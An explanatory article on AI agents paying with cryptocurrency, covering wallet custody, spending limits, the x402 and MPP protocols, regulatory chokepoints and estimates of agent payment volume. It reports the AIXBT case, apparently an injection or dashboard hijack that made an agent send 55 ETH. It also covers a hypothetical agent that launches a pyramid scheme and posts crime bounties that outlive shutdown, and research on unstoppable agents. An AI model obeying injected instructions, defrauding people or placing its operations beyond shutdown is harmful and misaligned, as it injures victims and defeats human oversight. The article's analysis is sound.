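# Can AI agents pay with cryptocurrency without banks or other regulated firms?

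## What does a crypto wallet let an AI agent do that a bank account does not?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions, such as calling online services or spending money, with little or no human approval of each step. Many tasks people want agents to do cost money, so companies have been building ways for agents to pay. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe offer tools that let an agent spend a customer's ordinary money through banks and card networks. Other companies give agents cryptocurrency, which is digital money recorded on a network of computers that no bank runs. These agents pay through a wallet, which is software that stores the secret numbers controlling the money and uses them to sign payments.

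An AI agent can pay from a bank account or a crypto wallet without asking a person each time. A bank has to agree to open the account and can decline any payment from it, while a wallet needs nobody's approval. A program can create a wallet in under a second, receive money into it and pay anyone else who has one. Once a payment has gone through, normally nobody can reverse it. People disagree about how much freedom this gives agents in practice, because firms that can refuse service are still involved at several steps.

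### Twenty dollars through a bank

Suppose an agent has to pay a data seller 20 dollars. It can't open a bank account itself, because banks must by law verify their customers' identities ("know your customer", or KYC), and a program has no identity to verify. So its owner opens the account and gives the agent a card number or access to payment software. The bank can turn the owner down as a customer.

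When an agent orders a 20-dollar payment from its owner's bank account, the bank checks the balance, signs of fraud, and government sanctions lists. It can decline the payment or hold it until the owner confirms. Otherwise, it deducts the money from the owner's balance and sends the payment through a clearing system, which banks use to settle what they owe each other. The seller's bank then adds the money to the seller's balance, unless it returns the payment or has locked the seller's account. Even then, the banks can often reverse the payment, for example if the agent paid the wrong seller.

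When a customer sends money to an account at another bank, each bank updates its own records, so either can refuse the payment. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, call this a chokepoint. To stop a payment, a government can require the banks to watch for it, halt it or freeze the accounts on either side.

### The same twenty dollars between two wallets

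A blockchain is a ledger kept by many computers, called nodes. Each node stores a full copy, and together they add new entries in batches called blocks. Bitcoin and Ethereum are the best-known blockchains. No single company owns the ledger, so none can refuse an entry the way a bank can. The network uses cryptography to check that an order to move money comes from the right person.

An AI agent can create a crypto wallet without applying to anyone, because nobody issues the address. Wallet software picks a private key, a random whole number *k* with up to 256 binary digits, and uses it to compute a public key, *K* = *k* × *G*. Here *G* is a fixed point on a particular curve, and the multiplication means adding *k* copies of *G* together by the curve's own rules. Computing *K* from *k* takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to compute *k* from *K* on today's computers in any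 useful amount of time. On Ethereum, the address, which works like an account number, is the last 160 binary digits of a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of *K*. A computer can do all this offline. Whoever has *k* controls the money, whether that is a person, a company or a program.

The seller wants dollars, and the price of ether, Ethereum's own currency, changes. So the agent pays in a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. The best known are USDT, which Tether issues, and USDC, which Circle issues. On Ethereum, USDC is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds funds and moves them by fixed rules. The program keeps a table of addresses and balances. To pay 20 dollars, the agent gets the program to subtract 20 from its balance and add 20 to the seller's.

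The payment runs like this:

1. The agent's address needs some USDC. If the owner buys it with bank money at an exchange, or at some other "on-ramp", that company checks the owner's identity and can refuse the sale. If somebody else's wallet sends it, no firm checks anyone at this point.
2. The wallet writes an instruction to the USDC contract: transfer 20,000,000 units (the contract counts in millionths of a dollar) to the seller's address. It adds a serial number, so that nobody can submit the same instruction twice, and signs the whole thing with *k*. Anyone can verify the signature without learning *k*. Only the keeper of the key can refuse here.
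3. The sender offers the network a fee, called gas, equal to the amount of computation times a price per unit. A token transfer uses roughly 50,000 units. At a price of one billionth of an ether per unit that comes to 0.00005 ether, or ten cents if an ether sells for 2,000 dollars. Some companies pay the gas for their users, and a company that pays it can also decline to.
4. The wallet sends the signed transaction to a node, which passes it on. Any one node can ignore it, but the others will still take it.
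5. An operator somewhere on the network puts the transaction into a block. Ethereum picks these operators in proportion to the ether they have deposited as a stake, and Bitcoin in proportion to the computing work they do. Any one of them can leave a transaction out, and a later one can put it in. Keeping it out for good would take a majority of the stake or of the work.
6. Every node runs the contract. The transfer fails if the balance is under 20 dollars. It also fails if Circle has frozen either address.
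7. The seller can now spend the 20 dollars with anyone who takes USDC, or sell them for bank money at an exchange (an "off-ramp"), which can refuse.

This applies to networks with many independent operators, and not every network has them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, describes many projects in the field as "decentralized in name only". Where one company orders the transactions, step 5 looks much more like what a bank does.

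Three firms on the list could have refused: an exchange at either end and Circle in the middle. An agent that pays in ether or bitcoin avoids Circle, because those currencies have no issuer, but its balance may lose value before its next bill. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, finds that agents on blockchains mainly use stablecoins, particularly USDC, because they need predictable prices. He also reports an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute gave 36 language models about 9,000 open-ended decisions about money. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53 percent of the time and bitcoin as a long-term store of value 79 percent of the time. The payments result is easier to believe than the bitcoin one, because the institute has an interest in findings that favor bitcoin.

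A *regulated intermediary* is a firm in the path of a payment that is legally required to identify its customers, or to refuse, report or freeze payments. Banks, exchanges and the large stablecoin issuers are regulated intermediaries, but the node operators in steps 4 and 5 generally aren't. American rules have drawn a similar line since 2013, when FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, classified "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not "users". Someone who holds coins and spends them is a user. According to Allen and colleagues, an agent that holds its own keys and pays other wallets directly is in much the same position, well away from the on- and off-ramps where the rules mostly apply.

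*Chokepoint* is a broader term for any place in a payment's path where someone can in practice stop it. The agent's server is one if someone can switch it off, even if that person is unknown to financial regulators.

### Who keeps the key

Step 2 gives all the power to whoever holds the private key. A company can hold it, the owner can hold it and give the agent an allowance, or the agent can hold it itself.

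Coinbase, the American exchange, sells the company-kept version as Agentic Wallets, launched on February 11, 2026. The agent sends, trades and pays through ready-made commands. The launch post, *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), describes three controls: a spending limit per session, a spending limit per transaction, and automatic screening that blocks high-risk payments. The private key stays in Coinbase's infrastructure and is never exposed to the language model. The owner signs in with an emailed code and can add money through Coinbase's own on-ramp, according to the documentation for Base, the blockchain network Coinbase launched.

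Reppel and Nickerson nevertheless call the wallets "non-custodial" because the keys sit in trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Coinbase says in *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* that even it cannot access the unencrypted keys. If so, Coinbase can't copy a key and take the money. But it can still refuse a payment. Coinbase says it checks every transfer against the lists of OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, and blocks matches before they reach the blockchain. For someone asking who can stop the agent, this is a hosted wallet, because both the owner and Coinbase can.

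An outage at Coinbase can also stop an agent's payments. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud service took down Coinbase and several other platforms, while the blockchains kept running, as Wu notes.

Circle has a competing product in which every signature needs two separate shares of a key. Circle says it can't move the money without the owner's authorization, but it also screens each transfer against sanctions controls before submitting it. If an agent keeps USDC in a Circle wallet, Circle can block a payment either through the wallet or through the token's own contract.

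With delegated limits, the money sits in a smart contract account controlled by the owner's key. The agent has its own key, which cannot spend from the account until the owner signs a permission naming it. Base's *Use Spend Permissions* describes a version in which the agent can then move funds within the limits without further signatures from the owner. In a Coinbase example, the permission specifies the account, the spender, the token (USDC), an allowance of 0.01 and a period of one day. The contract rejects any payment that would take the agent's total spending in the current period over the allowance.

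If a wallet limits an agent to a fixed allowance per period, the most its owner can lose is that allowance times the number of periods before somebody notices a problem. At a cent a day, an agent that goes completely wrong costs its owner 3.65 dollars a year. The blockchain enforces the limit, so it holds even if a thief takes over the agent and its key.

The owner ends the arrangement by revoking the permission, and Base lets the spender's side revoke it too. The owner has to remember to revoke it. According to the trade site Stablecoin Insider, logging out of the software leaves the permission in force because the permission is on the blockchain and the login isn't. MetaMask, which makes a popular wallet for people, also lets agents request a capped allowance, which the user reads and can sometimes edit before approving. Cloudflare has announced "virtual wallets" for agents, with a spending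 limit that the human account holder sets.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent holds the key, typically as a line of text on the machine where it runs. No company screens its payments and no contract caps them. The owner can stop the agent by turning off the machine, or by using a copy of the key to move the money out before the agent spends it. A stablecoin's issuer can still freeze the coins at the address, but nobody can cancel the key. Stablecoin Insider advises treating any key an agent has seen as live until the address is empty, because there is no way to know where copies have ended up.

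Nobody has to set up a wallet for an agent, either. Marino and Juels observe that an agent without any wallet product could write its own tools from the same public software libraries that human programmers use. The controls in a hosted wallet therefore protect an owner who chooses to use them, but do little to restrain an owner or agent that would rather avoid them.

### The case that wallets create new dangers

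Marino and Juels, of Cambridge and Cornell Tech, think this leads to kinds of AI harm that don't arise when an agent spends ordinary money. Their argument, which they first made in 2025 and have since revised to cover events of 2026, is based on four properties of blockchains.

*Sovereignty* means that no intermediary, such as a bank or government, can freeze an account or halt a transaction. *Immutability* means that nobody can edit past entries in the ledger or, in most cases, change a smart contract once it is running. *Pseudonymity* means that everybody can see which address paid which, but the ledger doesn't show who controls an address, or whether it is a person at all. *Trustless exchange* means that a smart contract can hold a payment and release it automatically when a condition is met, so two strangers can do business even if they have no reason to trust each other and no court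 to settle disputes.

The paper's running example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Victims can't get their money back, and investigators may not be able to connect the contract to the agent. Even if the operator shuts the agent down, the contract keeps running and taking money from new people. The agent could also post a contract that rewards whoever carries out some crime, and that offer would also remain open after the agent was shut down.

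People already run pyramid schemes on blockchains, so one objection is that AI agents would only repeat old harms. Marino and Juels reply that agents bring scale, a tendency to make mistakes or pursue goals nobody intended, and a tendency to adopt intermediate goals, of which getting money is the most generally useful. This seems right as a reason to expect more harm, but less convincing as a reason to expect a new kind of harm, since a human swindler's contract is just as hard to switch off. The new element is the possibility that no person meant the harm, which leaves prosecutors without the defendant they would normally look for.

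### Two payments that nobody could undo

Immutability is the easiest of the four properties to see in practice, because agents have already sent large sums by mistake or under attack. Marino and Juels open with two such cases, though the details of both differ from their description.

By one account, an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip somebody $100 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, but sent tokens worth $450,000 instead. Its owner, pashpashpash, gives a different account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, and had a wallet containing $50,000, a Twitter account and instructions to have fun. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in its name, LOBSTAR, and gave it five percent of all the tokens. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR at a time and sending it to people who begged from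 it online.

Then the agent's session crashed because a tool name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The owner started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent picked up the habit again but did not learn that it already owned a large number of tokens. When someone asked for 4 SOL, about 320 dollars, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly 300 dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent every one.

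The agent meant to give about 300 dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, and the mistake came from lost memory, not a hack. The 450,000 dollar figure is the market price times five percent of the coin's supply. The coin was only days old, and anyone trying to sell that much at once would probably have got far less. The wallet ended the day with over 300,000 dollars because the publicity set off a burst of trading and the agent collected fees on it.

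A bank would most likely have questioned a payment about 1,500 times the usual size. A Coinbase-style allowance would have prevented it, because each permission is for a specific token, and an agent with a USDC allowance cannot send LOBSTAR.

AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether on March 18, 2025, then worth around 100,000 dollars. Marino and Juels attribute the loss to a command injection attack, in which an attacker slips instructions into a system that then carries them out. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported that the attacker had likely manipulated the agent through social media posts while also gaining some unauthorized control over its operations. The agent's own account seemed to agree that it had been manipulated, posting that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH", according to Protos' *‘AI’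 crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. Its human maintainer denied this, saying that somebody broke into the dashboard that controls the agent and queued two malicious replies, and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* lists the loss as 55.5 ether, about 106,200 dollars, and classifies the case as fraudulent prompts through the dashboard.

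The maintainer has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation in which the agent wasn't fooled. But the agent's post is weak evidence too, since a language model has no special insight into how an attacker got in, and the same account also gave the loss as only 30 ether. If the maintainer is right, we learn little about agents from the incident, because a thief with the password to a company's payment software can steal from a bank account as well. After the theft, the team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys, which protects only the ether it still has. There is "no undo button" with a blockchain, as Wu puts it, whereas with a bank the team would at least have had somebody to call.

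Marino and Juels list exceptions to that rule. The people who run Ethereum have agreed to roll back its history at least once, and some smart contracts contain "escape hatches" that let their makers intervene, but neither is much help to someone who has lost 55 ether.

### Automation or autonomy

Marino and Juels write that none of the controls banks exercise are viable on a blockchain, "by design", but they qualify this claim. They say governments can exert control at the on- and off-ramps and at hosted wallets, and stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens or block addresses. They accept that these controls, where they exist, make the harms milder, and several of their proposed defenses rely on them. One would require proof of human approval before an unusual stablecoin payment goes through.

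They reply that users can get round the controls because some exchanges and issuers check very little or operate where regulation is weak, and because mixers, which pool many people's funds, hide where money came from. Their evidence comes from human money launderers, and they acknowledge that they are presuming agents will find the same methods attractive. The argument therefore depends on how easily each control can be evaded, which is a factual question with a different answer for exchanges, issuers and mixers.

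Allen and colleagues criticize the marketing claim that an agent with a wallet is autonomous because it can earn, spend and "survive" on its own. They think the word "autonomous" conflates several different things. An agent has *intelligence autonomy* if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. A system has *execution autonomy* if outsiders can't tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which is what people mean when they call a smart contract autonomous. A wallet provides neither, since it doesn't make the model any smarter or stop an administrator from turning off the server. It does give the agent *automation*, the ability to make payments without a person approving each one. Conventional finance can provide that too, and Marino and Juels themselves cite card-network products that do.

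The survey, which Juels co-edited, also acknowledges that blockchain payments have what it calls neutrality and censorship resistance, which conventional payments lack. The network treats an agent's transaction like anyone else's. The two works largely agree that an agent with its own key can pay in ways that are hard for any firm to block, at least when the money isn't a stablecoin. They differ in emphasis over the agent itself and whether someone can always shut it down.

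Somebody can shut down most agents today. Wu observes that most deployments come with spending limits and a fixed list of permitted actions, and that existing law can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys. But an operator who profits from what an agent does has no reason to shut it down, and when an anonymous developer runs the agent on machines in several countries, the authorities may not know who can. Allen and colleagues give a section of their survey to what they call unstoppable autonomous agents, and they list how to detect and shut down such agents as an open research problem. Financial enforcement works by finding the operator of a service, and they write that it is unclear whom enforcement would reach if no human directs the agent's transactions.

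A wallet alone doesn't make an agent independent of other people. The agent still has to run on a computer whose owner expects payment. If the only copy of the key is lost with that computer, the money stays publicly visible at its address, but neither the agent nor its owner can ever spend it.

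## How does an agent pay for an online service in stablecoins?

The most widely used way for an agent to pay for an online service is x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for a web request with a stablecoin. Web servers start each reply with a three-digit code, such as 404 for a missing page, and the web's designers reserved 402 for "Payment Required". *Activating HTTP 402* (Holbein, 2025) reports that they had some form of digital cash in mind. None existed, and the code went unused for about thirty years until Coinbase built x402 on it in May 2025. Coinbase has since given the protocol to a foundation, which began operating under the nonprofit Linux Foundation on July 14, 2026. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe have joined, according to *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project* (Dautner, 2026).

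### Buying one cent of market data

*x402 Specification v2* gives the example of a request for market data that costs one cent. The seller usually uses a facilitator, a service that checks an x402 payment, sends it to the blockchain and pays the gas fee.

The agent first requests the data the way a browser requests a page. The server replies with code 402 and a list of payment options. Each option gives a network, a token, an amount, the seller's address, a time limit and a payment scheme. Here the token is USDC, the amount is 10,000 millionths of a dollar (one cent), and the limit is 60 seconds. The scheme is "exact", which means the buyer pays a fixed sum. If the seller lists several options, the agent picks one.

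In an ordinary transfer, the agent's wallet would now send a transaction and pay gas for it. With x402 the agent only signs a message that allows somebody else to make the transfer. The USDC contract has a function for this, called transferWithAuthorization, and the message has six fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| from | the agent's address | who pays |
| to | the seller's address | who receives the money |
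| value | 10000 | the price, one cent |
| validAfter | 1740672089 | start time, in seconds since the beginning of 1970 |
| validBefore | 1740672154 | expiry time, 65 seconds later |
| nonce | a random 32-byte number | prevents a second use of the same message |

The signature covers every field, so changing the amount or the payee would invalidate it. As *Exact Scheme* points out, the facilitator can therefore send the money only to the address the seller gave.

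The agent repeats its request with the signed message attached, and the server forwards the message to the facilitator. The facilitator checks that:

1. the signature is valid
2. the agent's address holds enough USDC
3. the amount covers the price
4. the message is within its time window
5. the details match what the seller asked for
6. a simulated transfer succeeds

The simulation should also catch frozen coins, so the agent would get a refusal before the seller had done any work.

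If the message passes, the server prepares the data and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator puts the message into a transaction, pays the gas, submits it to the blockchain and waits for confirmation. The USDC contract checks the signature again, records the nonce as used and moves one cent. The facilitator sends the server the transaction's identifier, and the server sends the agent the data with a receipt. According to Holbein, the whole exchange takes about two seconds.

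The seller and the buyer each take a small risk. An agent could pass the check and then empty its wallet before settlement. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) traces several kinds of bug to this gap between check and settlement. In the sequence that x402's *Facilitator* describes, the server holds the data back until the payment settles, so a seller who follows it loses only the cost of preparing the data. The buyer could pay and never receive the data, because the blockchain can't force a server to deliver. Holbein thinks a 402 reply fits the ordinary legal idea of a contract offer, which would give a cheated buyer a claim, but hardly anyone will sue over a one-cent payment.

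### Why small payments moved first

A typical American card processor charges an online seller 30 cents plus 2.9 percent of the price, so the fee on a one-cent sale would be about 30 cents. For payments by agents, Stripe's *Machine payments* lists a minimum of 50 cents by card and one cent in USDC.

Coinbase, which runs a facilitator for other companies' sellers, charges nothing for a seller's first 1,000 blockchain transactions each month and a tenth of a cent for each one after that. This is probably below cost. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that facilitators paid about $355,583 in gas for 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, or about a quarter of a cent each. Coinbase may accept the loss because it also collects fees as the operator of Base. A seller who had to pay the average gas would lose about a quarter of the price on a one-cent sale.

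Whether x402 is cheaper than cards depends on who is buying. Suppose a seller handles 10,000 one-cent calls a month, worth 100 dollars in total. Separate card payments would cost over 3,000 dollars in fees, while Coinbase's facilitator would cost 9 dollars. But if one customer makes all the calls, that customer can buy 100 dollars of credit with a single card payment, and the fee is 3.20 dollars. Prepaid credit is therefore cheaper than x402 for a regular customer, and companies that sell data or computing to software have long billed this way.

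Cards work badly when an agent wants one call from a new seller it may never use again. Someone would have to open an account first, and the 30-cent card fee can't be spread over later purchases. With x402, the agent needs only a funded wallet. The seller can also safely serve a stranger, because the buyer can't reverse the payment later, as card customers often can.

Card companies have been adapting their networks to agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets an agent spend with a limited card credential, but each purchase still needs its own authorization from the card network. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents, think this suits frequent small payments badly. Coinbase reports more than 100 million payments through its facilitator, totaling 28 million dollars. The average payment is about 28 cents, less than the fixed part of a card fee, although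 a lot of x402 traffic is operators paying themselves.

### Sessions, and Google's alternative

A gas fee of a quarter of a cent is too high for a purchase priced at a hundredth of a cent, such as one reading from a weather sensor. Stripe and Tempo, a payments blockchain that Stripe helped start, designed the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) partly for such small payments. They released it on March 18, 2026, according to Eco's *Stripe Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)*.

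An MPP purchase starts like an x402 purchase. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, and the agent arranges payment and repeats the request with proof attached. A seller can accept stablecoins, cards through Stripe, or other methods, according to Cloudflare's *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)*. If the agent pays by card, the card network and the bank can refuse the payment as usual.

In a session, the agent authorizes a limit once and then makes many small payments within it. Say the limit is one dollar and each lookup costs a tenth of a cent. The agent locks up the dollar in a smart contract. With each lookup it signs a note for the running total, first 0.1 cents, then 0.2, and so on. The seller checks each signature on its own computer, which costs no gas, and keeps only the latest note. After 40 lookups the seller submits the latest note, for four cents, and the other 96 cents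 return to the agent.

In a session, the blockchain records an opening and a closing instead of 40 payments. Stripe lets sellers charge fractions of a cent this way, as long as the final settlement is at least one cent. Coinbase's facilitator now offers a similar method, in which one transaction can settle thousands of payments. Sessions also leave fewer chances for anyone to intervene, because the network operator and the token's issuer process only the opening and the closing.

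Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is a way to prove that a user authorized a purchase. The user signs a "mandate" that says what the agent may buy, for example a pair of shoes for at most 100 dollars. The merchant and the payment company can check the mandate and produce it in a dispute. AP2 doesn't move the money itself, so the payment can go by card, bank transfer or stablecoin, including over x402. A mandate gives a bank a reason to approve an agent's payment, whereas x402 on its own requires only a valid signature from a wallet with enough money in it.

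### Who could refuse the one-cent payment

Five parties have a part in a typical x402 payment on Base.

| Party | Does a financial regulator supervise it? | Does it screen addresses? | Could it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet provider | Coinbase, yes. Software the agent runs itself, no. | Coinbase, yes. The agent's own software, no. | Coinbase could. With a self-held key, only the key holder could. |
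| Facilitator | Coinbase, yes. For others the law is unsettled. | Coinbase does. Many others don't advertise it. | Yes, but the seller can use another one or none. |
| Operator of Base (Coinbase) | The company, yes. No specific rule covers ordering transactions. | Not that anyone has reported | Yes |
| Issuer of USDC (Circle) | Yes | It keeps a list of frozen addresses. | Yes, on every network where it issues USDC |
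| Merchant | Usually not | Its own choice | Yes |

Coinbase's facilitator checks payments against OFAC's sanctions lists and runs "know your transaction" checks, which look for addresses with a risky history. It declines payments that fail. A seller needs a key from Coinbase to use it, so Coinbase can turn away sellers as well as buyers. Other facilitators are less strict. The directory xpay, which comes from a company in the business, lists eight facilitators and shows compliance features for three. A buyer whose address Coinbase declines may therefore be able to pay a seller who uses a different facilitator.

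No US regulator has published a view on the legal status of facilitators. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reported in August that the US government had issued no rules of its own for x402. Holbein, a lawyer at a trade-law firm, wrote in late 2025 that no US statute, regulation or formal guidance specifically addressed it. In his view, a facilitator's status under FinCEN's rules depends on what it does with customers' money. He thinks Coinbase's service looks very much like an existing regulated payment processor, and that a self-run facilitator would almost certainly need licenses if it pooled customers' funds or exchanged them for dollars.

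A facilitator following the "exact" scheme passes on a signed message and never holds the money. Coinbase's *Facilitator* says the service is not a custodian. *Regulating Cryptocurrency Non-Custodial Service Providers Through Bank Secrecy Act*, an article in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, argues that the main American law against money laundering does not bind crypto services that don't hold customers' funds. If that is right, a simple facilitator has no duty to identify anyone. It would still have to obey sanctions, which apply to every American company whether or not it holds the money. An American facilitator that skips sanctions screening is therefore taking a legal risk even if the article is right.

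Coinbase also runs the sequencer for Base, the computer that orders the network's transactions. The terms of service from Base (2024) include the statement "we do not control Base", but they also set conditions for using the "Coinbase Sequencer". If the sequencer ignores someone's transactions, they can submit them through Ethereum instead, and Base's design then forces the network to include them within several hours. That is too slow for x402 payments like the one in the example, where the agent's authorization expires after about a minute.

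Merchants can refuse any customer, but to find out who is behind a paying address, they have to ask the agent to sign in. They can also leave this to another company. Coinbase's business accounts now accept payments from agents, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026).

### Does it still rest on a few companies?

People in the industry call x402 permissionless, meaning anyone can use it without an account, an application or an identity check. But a payment may involve Coinbase as the agent's wallet provider, the seller's facilitator, the operator of Base and the holder of the seller's account. In that case, Circle would be the only other financial firm involved. Coinbase's software kit for sellers connects to its own facilitator by default. Coinbase adds a service to the Bazaar, its catalog of paid services for agents, once that facilitator has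 settled a payment for the service. Ling and colleagues found 30 facilitators on Base, but the largest handled 64 percent of payments there, and the largest on Solana handled 68 percent.

Defenders reply that anyone can run a facilitator or move to another network, which is technically true. A seller can also check and settle payments itself, without a facilitator. Fireblocks, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, publishes an open-source facilitator for sellers to run. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* notes that anyone can broadcast a signed x402 authorization. The paper discusses this as a security problem, since an outsider can submit the payment before the facilitator does. The same fact also means that no facilitator has exclusive control over a payment once the agent has signed it.

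However, this freedom belongs mostly to the seller. An agent can choose among the payment options a seller lists, but it can't choose the facilitator. If Coinbase declines the agent's address, the agent can't get around this by broadcasting the payment itself, because the seller's server still waits for Coinbase's approval. The agent has to find a seller who uses a different facilitator.

Most sellers have little reason to switch. They would probably pay more per transaction, and they would have to run the software or find another company to do it. On Solana, a seller who settles payments directly must also build its own protection against buyers who use one payment for two purchases. In return, the seller would gain a few customers whose addresses Coinbase considers risky, and the coins they pay with might be hard to cash in later.

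Switching networks helps a little more. Ling and colleagues counted 25,411 services in the Bazaar in June 2026, and 42 percent of them accepted payment on Solana. Nearly all of those also accepted Base, so an agent that couldn't pay on Base could still buy from them on Solana. The Bazaar is Coinbase's catalog, so it probably underrepresents sellers who avoid Coinbase's services.

Circle is harder to avoid because it can freeze USDC on both Solana and Base, whichever facilitator handles the payment. The protocol also supports other tokens, including some with no issuer that could freeze them, but the seller has to accept them.

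x402 could also move closer to the banks. The specification lets a seller ask for ordinary currency instead of a token, and its examples of network names include American and European bank transfers. PayPal joined the foundation's governing board in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* lists cards among the payment methods that x402 can support. An agent that pays by card over x402 sends the same kinds of web message, but a bank has to approve the payment.

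## How much of this payment traffic comes from AI agents?

AI agents account for very little of the money that moves over x402, and most x402 payments aren't purchases. Analysts who have examined the reported totals estimate that agents pay between about $5,000 and $120,000 a month, depending on what counts as an agent. Nobody can be much more exact, because a blockchain records which wallet paid but not what kind of software controlled it.

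### Why the number of payments says so little

A short script can request a paid web page every minute and sign each payment. An AI agent that decides to buy the same page leaves an identical record, because the signed message doesn't show whether a language model made the decision.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a wallet on Base that has paid a single seller about three times a second since mid-July. In 52 days it made 13.2 million payments of around 0.7 cents each, at 183,820 different prices. The changing prices suggest the buyer is paying for something metered, such as a language model's output, which an agent might well buy. But paying one seller without pause suggests a script. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, counts the wallet as an agent but acknowledges that the ledger can't show whether an AI is behind it.

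Fake payments are also nearly free. The facilitator pays the gas, so an operator with two wallets can pay itself repeatedly with the same money. Operators have a reason to do this because public indexes such as x402scan rank services by completed payments, and the promoters of some tokens advertise payment volume.

Coinbase's facilitator charged nothing per payment until January 1, 2026. When the fee began, daily payments on Base fell by roughly 684,000, the largest lasting drop Ling and colleagues found. Some of the biggest operators that were paying themselves wound down in the same weeks, so the fee may not be the only cause.

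### Tracing where the money went

Ling and colleagues tried to separate real customers from operators paying themselves. They collected every USDC transfer on Base between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026 that used the signed-authorization function and came through one of 30 known facilitators. There were 136.7 million such payments, worth $44.1 million.

Next they traced where each paying wallet got its money and where the sellers sent their takings. They grouped wallets that shared a funder into clusters, leaving out exchanges and other services that fund unrelated people. They then sorted every payment by what the trace could prove:

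| Group | What the trace shows | Share of the 136.7 million payments | Share of the $44.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and seller belong to one linked cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The seller is outside any cluster the payer belongs to | 15.0% | 29.1% |

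Three wallets made almost all the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times, mostly in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. In the largest internal cluster, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to a hub advertised as lnpay. The hub took in $415,765 and returned 98.3 percent of it to the wallet that had funded the cluster. This cluster made 23 percent of all payments at a net cost of $6,917.

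Ling and colleagues don't accuse these operators of fraud, because an internal cluster could be a company that keeps wallets for real customers and settles its own books on the blockchain. They therefore give a range for genuine, independent trade, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower limit counts only unattributed money that reached a service in the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalog, and the upper limit includes everything they couldn't prove fictitious.

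The upper limit is probably too high because it includes every internal payment, and the lower limit is probably too low because it leaves out any seller outside one catalog. To study the unattributed group, the researchers had seven people label 500 payers as genuine or not, then trained statistical models on the labels. The models classified 87.8 percent of the group's 457,400 payers as behaving like operators' wallets. This suggests that the true figure is closer to the lower limit, but the percentage is a share of payers, not of money. The researchers also warn that the labelers may have mistaken real agents for fakes, since both are automated.

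Even the genuine payments needn't come from AI. A weather station's script that buys a forecast every hour is an independent customer too.

### Telling agents from scripts

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to measure the agents' share. He started with all payments through known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, which came to $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements. He then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which left about $25.6 million.

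He then applied two tests to the payers. The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if a facilitator broadcast its payments and those payments varied in amount and averaged under a dollar. These payers account for 7.5 percent of the $25.6 million, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also requires that the pattern lasted for months and that the payer either registered in a public directory of agents or paid more than one seller. Payers who meet it account for 0.6 percent, or about $154,000. Over sixteen months, the two totals average roughly $120,000 and $10,000 a month. Hodge's own monthly figure for 2026, $5,000 to $11,000, is consistent with the strict result.

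The estimate depends heavily on the rule about varying amounts. Hodge assumes that an agent shops around, while a script buys one thing at one price. He warns that this may miss single-purpose agents that pay one service over and over. The omission could be large, because it is quite ordinary for an agent to call the same one-cent search tool all day, so the 7.5 percent is not a true maximum. The test can also count plain scripts as agents. A script that buys a model's output by length pays a different amount each time, so it would pass the permissive test.

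Ling and colleagues also found that buyers of advertised services were much more active at some hours than others, while the fictitious payers were almost equally active around the clock. Much of the genuine demand probably follows human working hours, as one would expect if agents and scripts mostly work for people.

### Where the larger figures come from

On October 14, 2026, Chainalysis, another analytics company, reported more than 138 million x402 payments on Base. A Fortune story, *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), presented this as a boom in agents' buying. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives the total as 138.5 million by the end of September. This is within two percent of the raw count that Ling and colleagues started from, so it very probably includes payments that wallets made to themselves.

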